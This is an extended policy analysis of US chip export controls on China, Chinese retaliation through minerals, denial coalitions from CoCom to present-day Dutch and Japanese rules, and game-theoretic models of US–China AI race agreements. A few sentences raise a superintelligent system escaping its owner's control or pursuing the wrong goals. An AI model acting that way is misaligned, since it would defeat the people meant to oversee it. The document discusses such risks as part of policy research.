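China makes few advanced chips of its own. Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with all American production. In that estimate, Huawei would make the equivalent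 of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (a recent Nvidia chip) in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the American total of 6.89 million. Feith adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

Market share can overstate the strength of Chinese chipmakers, because the controls have removed their main competitor from the Chinese market. AgentScout (2026) reports a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply 50 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2026, up from about 10 percent in 2023. A home share can rise this much while the total supply falls. For example, if a country buys 100 foreign chips and 10 of its own, the home share is 9 percent. If it then buys 20 of each, the home share is 50 percent, but the country gets 40 chips instead of 110.

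### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, though this figure does not compare the two countries directly. Both estimates predate the strongest models of 2026 and cover only released models, and a company may wait months before releasing its best system.

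Better algorithms, the usual explanation for how China keeps up, account for only part of it. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. On that trend, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about 27 months. The observed lag is about a quarter of that, so Chinese developers must have other advantages from being followers.

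The gap between the two countries' total compute is larger than the gap between the compute behind their individual models. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, split evenly between five laboratories that each use a quarter of their share on their main model. China has ten units, split evenly between two laboratories that each use half. Each American model then gets five units and each Chinese model gets 2.5, so a tenfold gap between the countries is only a twofold gap between the models. Eight months of algorithmic progress would close that twofold gap.

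Chinese laboratories can also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, for a fraction of the original cost. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises work by CNAS researchers describing Chinese developers' campaigns to gain unauthorised access to American models for this purpose. Open publication also helps, because when a laboratory releases its weights or explains its methods, other laboratories do not need to repeat its experiments. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little over four months after o1's release. Egan says that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or informal conversations.

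Distillation needs a better model to copy, so it is far more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. Chip controls might therefore keep China from leading, even though they cannot keep it from following closely. That would satisfy a government that fears being overtaken, but not one that fears a loss of control over AI, because a Chinese laboratory could develop the same dangerous capability a few months later.

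The seven-month lag does not measure how much the controls have delayed China. American companies had a head start, more money and many of the leading researchers, so Chinese models might have trailed by several months even without the controls. Nobody has a good estimate of how far behind they would be if China could have bought every chip it wanted.

### Running AI at scale

Chips may matter more for running a model than for training it. A laboratory trains a model once, but it needs computing power for every question a customer asks and every hour an AI agent works. A country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model.

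There are signs that Chinese companies are already short of computing power. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president said that losing access to computing power could make a future model take longer to develop, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The executives may have overstated the harm because they dislike the rule, or understated it to avoid alarming investors.

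The shortage would matter most if AI systems took over AI research. If the leader ran 10,000 copies of such a system, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a rival with the same system and a tenth of the chips could run only 1,000, and might quickly fall further behind. Controls that look weak while both sides depend on human researchers could then become much more effective.

However, China may not need the largest systems to benefit from AI in its factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the compute needed for useful work, so Chinese manufacturers can keep deploying AI and collecting valuable data without the newest chips. In testimony to Congress, the China specialist Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. He attributed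 this partly to the shortage of compute and capital. Restricting chips is a poor way to prevent this kind of progress, but a rival would also have little reason to attack data centres over it.

### What China did in return

China made its first major reply in December 2024, a day after the new chip rules, by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. China produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban did not make Washington withdraw the rules.

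Rare earths proved more powerful. These metals are essential for the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, in response to Trump's tariffs. In May, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. When Washington let H20 sales resume in July, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision was part of the deal over magnets.

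The second round was more directly about technology. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies under the Affiliates Rule. On 9 October China announced much wider export controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case approval for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. This was the closest that China has come to export controls aimed at American AI. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

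Both governments have since extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. China has separately extended the pause in its export ban on gallium and the other minerals to 27 January, although Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that general licensing and a ban on sales to military users remain. In November 2026, rare-earth shipments to the United States were still far below their earlier level, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

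China therefore won real but limited concessions. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and allowed the sale of weaker chips, but never of Nvidia's best. It is hard to say how much of this China won by threatening to restrict supplies, since Nvidia was also lobbying for the chip sales.

### Economic dependence as a deterrent

A peer can deter an attack on its AI industry without nuclear weapons if the attacker's economy needs what the peer sells. Trade retaliation does much less damage than a nuclear strike, but the peer is far more likely to carry it out. The peer can also start with small restrictions, tighten them later, and lift them if the attacker backs down, which isn't possible with a missile strike.

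The cost condition set out earlier shows why this might lead a government to restrict some chips and not others. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a year of delay is worth 100. A moderate control gains six months, worth 50, and costs 20 in lost sales, for a net gain of 30. If China's retaliation would do 60 in damage, the control is worth imposing as long as the chance of retaliation is below 50 percent. A complete cut-off gains a full year and costs 40, for a net gain of 60, but it risks an embargo that would do 300 in damage, so it is worth imposing only if the chance of an embargo is below 20 percent. A government could reasonably choose the moderate control and reject the complete cut-off.

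The deterrent did not prevent the rule of November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but within a week after the rule took effect it extended the pause on its own minerals ban. One reason may be that retaliation would hurt China too. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* said Beijing needed to hold off on rare-earth controls because using them would wreck the truce, and that it saw Trump as its best hope of avoiding further curbs. American dependence on Chinese minerals and Chinese dependence on American trade therefore restrain both governments, but each can still take steps it expects the other to tolerate.

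This kind of deterrent also weakens with use, because customers look harder for another supplier each time a country cuts them off. Over ten years, China's minerals may prove easier to replace than American chips, as *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* predicts. But new mines and refineries take years to build, while the shortages of 2025 closed factories within weeks. China's leverage was at least strong enough to get Washington to make a deal in a dispute that lasted months.

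### Two readings of the record

Supporters of the controls can argue that they work slowly and that Washington kept undermining them. Chips wear out and become outdated, so a country that cannot replace them falls further behind every year. China's share of legally owned compute has been falling, and Huawei's output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. About half of China's compute seems to have come through smuggling and renting, which the US government could have done much more to prevent. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped the Biden-era caps in 2025 and did not replace them until November 2026, which let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres that Chinese companies used. The Council on Foreign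 Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

On this reading, the small gap between the two countries' models is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would achieve. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller expects the November 2026 rule to make a serious difference, because rented chips could have supplied a third of Chinese companies' compute in 2027.

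Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a Huawei chip when it could buy a better one from Nvidia. Now it has to, and its money and engineers help improve Huawei's hardware and software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese companies have begun to run open models on domestic chips and to train some on them, and that chip shortages probably encouraged many of China's advances in efficiency. The Chinese government has also put close to $100 billion into its main chip fund. If this continues, critics argue, the United States will have given up a lasting source of influence to gain a lead of a few years.

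The critics' case is weakest where they claim that the controls caused China's push for chip self-sufficiency. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency official policy in 2015, well before the controls. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says that American officials seem to have approved H200 sales partly to slow the push, but Beijing limited the imports to protect its own chipmakers. Selling China more chips may therefore do little to slow the push. But stopping the sales gives Chinese companies a stronger motive to join it, and The Straits Times reports that home-grown chips are turning from a backup plan into a priority.

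The readings differ more about the future than about the past, so the next few years should help to separate them.

| Measure | If the controls work slowly | If they mainly speed up self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| China's total compute once the rental rule bites | Falls well short of companies' plans | Dips, then recovers with domestic chips |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | About 1% by 2028 | Well above today's 4% |
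| Lag between the best models | Grows, especially for AI that needs many copies | Stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Chinese demand when Washington offers chips | Strong, with Beijing's approval | Weak, because domestic chips are good enough |

The evidence so far on chip quantity favours supporters of the controls. China's factories have not come close to replacing the chips the controls withhold, and shortages of equipment and memory will probably keep them from doing so before 2028. Critics may still be right about the 2030s. A government that expects the decisive period in AI to come within three years has reason to use its advantage in chips while it lasts, but one that expects a contest of several decades has reason to worry that the controls will create a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

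Even supporters defend the controls as a way to stay ahead of China, and current evidence suggests that lead is a matter of months. The first test of whether the controls can do more comes in February 2027, when foreign data centres must have a licence or give up their Chinese customers. Mint warns that the deadline could also start a rush to smuggle the same chips into China.

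## Coalitions: what more states add and what they cannot remove

China got around the American chip controls largely through third countries, where smugglers bought chips and Chinese companies rented them. If those countries had enforced the rules too, China would have much less computing power today. A group of states can also block China's access to parts of the supply chain that the United States does not control, share the cost of lost trade, and look less like one power protecting its lead. But China keeps its nuclear weapons, its engineers, its installed chips and all the knowledge gained in its laboratories, however many states join.

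Adding members to a coalition does least to strengthen the case for using force. Members can share the direct cost of an attack, but they do not reduce the loss from retaliation (L in the cost condition above). That loss may even grow, because the target has more countries to hit, and Japan and South Korea are well within range of Chinese missiles. A coalition's main advantage over a single state is in withholding goods, above all chips.

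### Who could cut off whom

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence, describes the AI chip supply chain as extremely narrow. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate high-bandwidth memory. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) adds that China dominates the processing of critical minerals.

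| Step | Main suppliers | China on its own | United States on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Capable designers who still use American software | Self-sufficient |
| Lithography | Netherlands; Japan for older machines | Cannot yet make advanced machines | No major maker |
| Other chipmaking machines | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Partial but growing | Strong, with gaps |
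| Fabrication | Taiwan, then South Korea and the United States | Older machines and low yields | Some plants, far short of demand |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Well behind | One company, with much of its production in Asia |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | Taiwan | Can package its own chips | Little so far |
| Minerals processing | China | Dominant | Relies on imports |

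Making a chip requires every step in the supply chain, so a coalition has to block only one, but it needs every country that can supply that step. The Netherlands alone can keep EUV machines from China, and China has never received one. Blocking older lithography machines also requires Japan, and blocking the other chipmaking tools requires the United States as well. To stop China from buying finished chips, the coalition would need the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Together, these five governments could cut China off from nearly all new foreign chips and the best machines for making its own, if the countries that smugglers pass through cooperated.

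The United States can do some of this alone. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and almost every chip factory uses American machines or software. But the United States still needs other governments to police their own ports and companies.

An embargo on the United States would need fewer members but is much harder to imagine. Taiwan alone could cut off the supply of most new American AI chips. Even the first wafers TSMC made for Nvidia in Arizona, in 2025, needed packaging in Taiwan. If South Korea also withheld its memory, little of the supply would be left. The Netherlands and Japan could withhold chipmaking machines from future American factories, though the effect would take years.

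All four rely to some degree on American military protection, and ASML's EUV machines use a light source from California, so China has little chance of organising them against the United States. China can withhold minerals itself, but it would have to blockade Taiwan to get the effect of a Taiwanese embargo. The United States could also withstand an embargo better than China could. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and an embargo would not remove the chips already there.

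### The Cold War embargo

The longest test of a denial coalition is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Through it the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) use its history in *Hard Then, Harder Now* to judge today's controls on China. CoCom's members met in Paris and negotiated lists of banned technologies under what they called a gentlemen's agreement, rather than a treaty.

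CoCom probably slowed Soviet progress, but the Soviet Union remained a military peer for four decades. The official who had directed the Defense Department's export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither separates the effect of the embargo from that of the Soviet economy's failings.

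By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working on stealing technology. Members also weakened the embargo themselves by granting thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration allowed one American company to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the best-known breach, one sale led to another. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned down Soviet requests for computer-controlled milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state company then supplied machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track.

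American attempts to force allies to cooperate did not work well either. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also bound European companies, including some with contracts for a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

Lind and Mastanduno think a coalition against China faces worse conditions than CoCom did against the Soviet Union. The Soviet army threatened most CoCom members directly, and the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Soviet factories were also bad at using foreign technology. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns. Chinese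 companies absorb foreign technology well and often improve on it.

The Soviet experience is more encouraging for the current controls in one respect. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line, Western companies had newer ones. Chips still improve quickly, so a copied design or a smuggled machine soon loses value.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The United States announced its October 2022 export controls before its allies had agreed to match them. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. ASML kept delivering some machines under existing licences until the end of that year. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment, especially the older type of lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used such machines to make Huawei's AI chips.

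The allies needed heavy persuasion. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress". Washington also warned allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. Japan avoided naming China in its rules and resisted extending them to chemicals, which it exports in large quantities. By mid-2025 South Korea had passed no such controls of its own, although its companies had cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American controls.

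*Selling the Forges of the Future* (House Select Committee on China, October 2025) describes how Chinese chipmakers kept buying from the five leading toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. China legally bought $38 billion of their equipment in 2024, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. This was 66 percent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 percent of the five companies' combined sales.

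Mismatched rules were part of the reason. The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened its controls on American exporters. heise online's *Lithography systems* names one ASML machine, the NXT:1980Di, that the company could still sell to China when the committee reported.

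The $38 billion overstates the failure. It includes tools for ordinary chips that nobody had tried to ban, and some of the buying was stockpiling, which should reduce later orders. The ban on EUV machines has held, and it is probably one reason Huawei still makes only a few percent as much AI compute as Nvidia. EUV machines have one supplier, while the older tools have several. The allied controls seem to have slowed China most where one government could completely block a step in the supply chain.

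### Why a few sellers are enough

Every member of a denial coalition wants the rival to fall behind, but each would prefer that other members give up their sales to it. In 2024 China provided up to 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Members also risk retaliation. Lind and Mastanduno report that China has threatened to cut off rare earths to South Korea if Korean equipment containing them goes to American military contractors.

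In a made-up example, three countries make 50, 30 and 20 units of a component, and the target wants 30. If the two larger suppliers refuse to sell to the target and the smallest sells its whole output to the target, the target gets 20 units. A coalition with 80 percent of world supply has then blocked only a third of what the target wanted. The remaining seller can also raise its price, so each country that joins the coalition makes staying out more profitable for the rest.

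The coalition could pay its members for lost sales. Those $38 billion of tools equal about 6 percent of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the largest American technology companies are spending on AI data centres in 2026, and the lost profits would be smaller than the lost sales. But a supplier also fears that its Chinese customers will never return once they have learned to use Chinese machines, and a yearly payment would not make up for that.

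Washington has relied more on threats, which have their own drawback. Egan warns that too much restriction may alienate allies and encourage other countries to build rival supply chains. This happened to American satellite makers, whose share of the world market fell from 63 percent to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign companies designed American parts out of their products to avoid American export rules.

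Members also need to believe that the effort will last. MIRI's *The Coalition* suggests that states may not commit resources until they are confident that the group can succeed. The American record since 2022 gives them little reason for such confidence. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that governments now negotiate export controls as part of trade deals, which puts the controls' credibility at risk. If the Dutch government gives up sales to support an American policy, it has to consider that Washington might soon drop that policy in exchange for magnets.

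A larger coalition is not always more legitimate. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that the established export-control regimes apply common rules without naming a target, and warns that controls aimed at particular states could undermine those regimes. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, succeeded CoCom and has 42 participants. It includes Russia, which has obstructed updates to the regime's control lists, and it lets each member decide what to export. Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new CoCom, because a formal bloc would force states such as South Korea to choose between their ally and their largest market.

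### Outpacing a rival

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, want democracies to stay ahead of China and other authoritarian states in AI. They propose a loose network that would build data centres across allied countries, approve each other's investments quickly, invest together in critical minerals, and give members preferential access to chips. They argue that a clear lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to neglect safety. They concede that the United States and its allies cannot indefinitely prevent authoritarian states from developing powerful AI.

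This is more achievable than stopping China, since companies already want to build and the members would gain from taking part. Spreading data centres across many countries would also make them harder for China to destroy. But a coalition that widened its lead every year could increase Beijing's fear of a decisive defeat. The plan gives China no reason to slow down, so it would do little for a government worried mainly about losing control of AI.

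### Restraining a rival

Miles Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues aims instead to make states keep to common safety and security standards. A state that refused inspection or broke the rules would first lose access to new chips, design tools and large cloud computers. It would then face tariffs, financial restrictions and embargoes, including on goods unrelated to AI. In extreme cases, such as a state removing human oversight from AI that does high-risk research, a coalition of compliant states would threaten military action. Brundage wants a clear trigger for each step, and wants compliant states to receive rewards such as early access to commercial AI.

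He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the coalition would be responding to a breach of a defined standard. The distinction could help hold a coalition together and make its intentions clearer. It would do much less to protect the coalition from a nuclear-armed target, especially one that had never accepted the standard. Against a peer, the economic steps look usable, but the threat of military action looks hardly more credible than it would from a single state.

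MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a similar last resort. Members would agree not to obstruct reasonable "protective actions", including narrowly targeted airstrikes at the extreme, against a state that was developing superintelligence. They would review each action for abuse. MIRI argues that the treaty could work even if some countries didn't join, provided its members controlled chips and the machines for making them. Non-members would lose access to both, and members could not fund or teach banned research abroad.

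The argument is persuasive for small holdouts, but it assumes that the United States and China have both joined. MIRI accepts that if only the leading country stopped, the second-place country would catch up and continue. A member that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its computing clusters, and would still face protective actions if it then raced for superintelligence. If that member were China or the United States, the coalition would again be trying to coerce a nuclear peer. Snidal's small groups, described earlier, reach their limit here because the states that matter most are also the targets.

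### Plans for middle powers

Some proposals start with countries that cannot win the AI race. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and doubts that any coalition of middle powers could come close to that sum. Such countries have more influence as suppliers and customers than as competitors.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty to restrain both superpowers without needing either to join at the start. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of the world's population. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and refuse AI services from outsiders. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would jointly escalate from sanctions to embargoes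 to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases claim a right of self-defence. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the group. If one superpower joined, the other would face isolation and might follow.

The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have more than a quarter of world output but only about 9 percent of world population. To meet the population threshold, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil. These thresholds measure the size of a market, but power over chips depends on a few states that may not join. Taiwan, the most important of them, would take a great risk by angering Washington, its main source of weapons. The United States could also make separate offers and threats to each member, whatever the treaty said about sharing the costs.

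Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced?* proposes a more limited goal for these states, which is guaranteed access to the best AI. In return, they would support the United States against China, and they would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China if Washington refused the deal. They could also demand a pause in AI development, though according to the essay Washington might refuse. The threat might win them better terms, but carrying it out would speed up China's project, so it is a poor way to restrain both superpowers. Washington might also doubt that Japan or Taiwan would ever carry it out.

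### Raising the price of continuing

No coalition described here has a convincing way to end a peer's AI project against its will. China could keep training models on the chips it has and make more of its own, and the United States could do so more easily. A coalition can slow the project and make it more expensive. Whether the peer then negotiates depends on how it rates its chances.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a peer values being first to superintelligence at 1,000 and the harm from an embargo at 200. If it thinks the embargo leaves it a 15 percent chance of winning, continuing is worth 150 minus 200, or -50, so almost any settlement would be better. If AI is already doing much of its research and it puts its chance at 60 percent, continuing is worth 400, and the same embargo would fail unless the coalition offered a settlement worth more than that. The middle-power treaty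 proposal concedes that even complete isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

Pressure is therefore most likely to produce talks if it starts early, when neither government is sure it can win. The coalition must also be willing to lift the embargo in exchange for limits on AI, and its own members must accept similar limits. If they kept racing, Beijing would reasonably conclude that they wanted it to lose, and it would have little to gain by agreeing.

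An embargo can also produce the kind of desperation Mueller saw in Japan in 1941. That summer, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil, which Japan could not replace. Japan negotiated for several months and then attacked all three.

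## Agreements between rivals, and the other choices left

Even if an embargo or the threat of sabotage led the United States and China to sign an agreement limiting AI, no court or police force could make either of them keep it. The agreement would last only while each government thought it was better off keeping it than breaking it. That would depend mainly on how much one side could gain by cheating before the other noticed, and on whether the other could still do anything about it.

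### When restraint holds without an enforcer

Suppose each country chooses to hold back or race in each round, which might last a year. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets T. If both hold back, each gets R, and if both race, each gets P. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P, so racing is better in any single round. But if the rounds continue, each country can threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats.

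Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ has to be at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient government would keep the agreement. If T is 50, δ has to be at least about 0.96.

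A government's δ reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a government values next year at 99 percent of this year but sees a 10 percent chance that a breakthrough will settle the contest first. Its δ is then about 0.89, which is enough when T is 5 but not when T is 50. AI that might be decisive therefore undermines restraint by making cheating more valuable and later punishment less certain.

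Fast detection helps an agreement hold, because a round lasts only as long as cheating can go unnoticed. If a government discounts the future by 10 percent a year and cheating would stay hidden for a year, the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the other side would notice within a month, δ is about 0.99. A cheater should also gain much less from a month of secret racing than from a year of it.

### How much trust an agreement needs

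A race to AGI may end when somebody wins, so the standard repeated game does not quite fit. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for RAND that allows for this. Two identical countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The winner receives a benefit, A. The loser can adopt the technology later, so it receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one country hurries, the careful one wins with probability x, less than half. If either hurries, both suffer a harm, c, that stands for accidents, misuse and war.

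A country that hurries alone raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both hurry. If it is less than c, it is stable for both to be careful or for both to hurry.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, a country that hurries alone gains 20. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
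|---|---|---|
| Careful, c = 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Hurries, c = 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Careful, c = 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Hurries, c = 30 | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, hurrying is better whatever the rival does. When c is 30, a country prefers to be careful if its rival is careful. It still hurries if its rival hurries, because it will suffer the loss anyway and may as well try to win.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is like the second case. They call it a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They address people who want the United States to race, and accept two of their assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make racing reckless. A rival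 that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, whoever ran it could overpower the institutions of a democracy.

In the example, the two papers' disagreement is about the size of c. A country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is greater than 20/c. When c is 30, it has to be at least 67 percent sure of this. When c is 100, 20 percent is enough. When c is below 20, it should not be careful even if it is certain that its rival will be. Katzke and Futerman are right that anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat a superpower should also put c very high. But a government can believe superintelligence has that military power and still think its own engineers will keep control, and that government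 still faces the prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Suppose c is 10, and both paces bring equal benefits until AGI arrives. By their formula, the threat of permanent racing then keeps both countries careful as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any one round. A country that cheats gains the extra 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but it makes the loss of 10 certain, since both countries will hurry from then on. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if the two sides make it while AGI still seems some way off.

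The model leaves out some things that matter. It assumes that hurrying changes who wins and how dangerous the result is, but not when AGI arrives. One country always gets AGI in the end in the model, so "careful" means a slower race. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks. If Washington instead put c at 10 and Beijing put it at 30, Washington would hurry, and Beijing would then hurry too.

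Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repetition, which usually helps cooperation. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. Abraham and colleagues reach much the same conclusion with a different model, so both RAND models suggest that a shared fear of the technology would do more than goodwill to bring about an agreement.

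### What rivals have agreed to before

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their most important weapons. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country defences against long-range missiles at only two sites, later reduced to one. An interim agreement from the same talks, known as SALT, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each country used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

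These agreements suited the repeated game well because a nationwide missile defence would have taken years to build in plain view, so a side that cheated could gain little before the other reacted. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down. One radar could not protect the country, and the treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002.

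Rivals can honour an agreement and still compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under SALT. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew. If an agreement limited chips, laboratories would similarly put more effort into improving algorithms.

The timing of SALT also suggests that an agreement is harder to reach while one side is ahead. The talks began once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It objected partly because the plan let the Americans keep their bombs until inspections were in place, while the Soviet Union would have had none. China, which is behind in compute, could see a freeze on AI the same way.

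The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, was a much worse failure. It banned germ weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

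The United States withstood two decades of this deception because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, so Soviet germ weapons could not decide the rivalry. It could therefore risk signing an agreement that nobody could check. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive could not take that risk. The Soviet programme also shows that laboratory work inside ordinary-looking institutes can stay hidden for a long time, and AI research is more like that work than like a missile silo.

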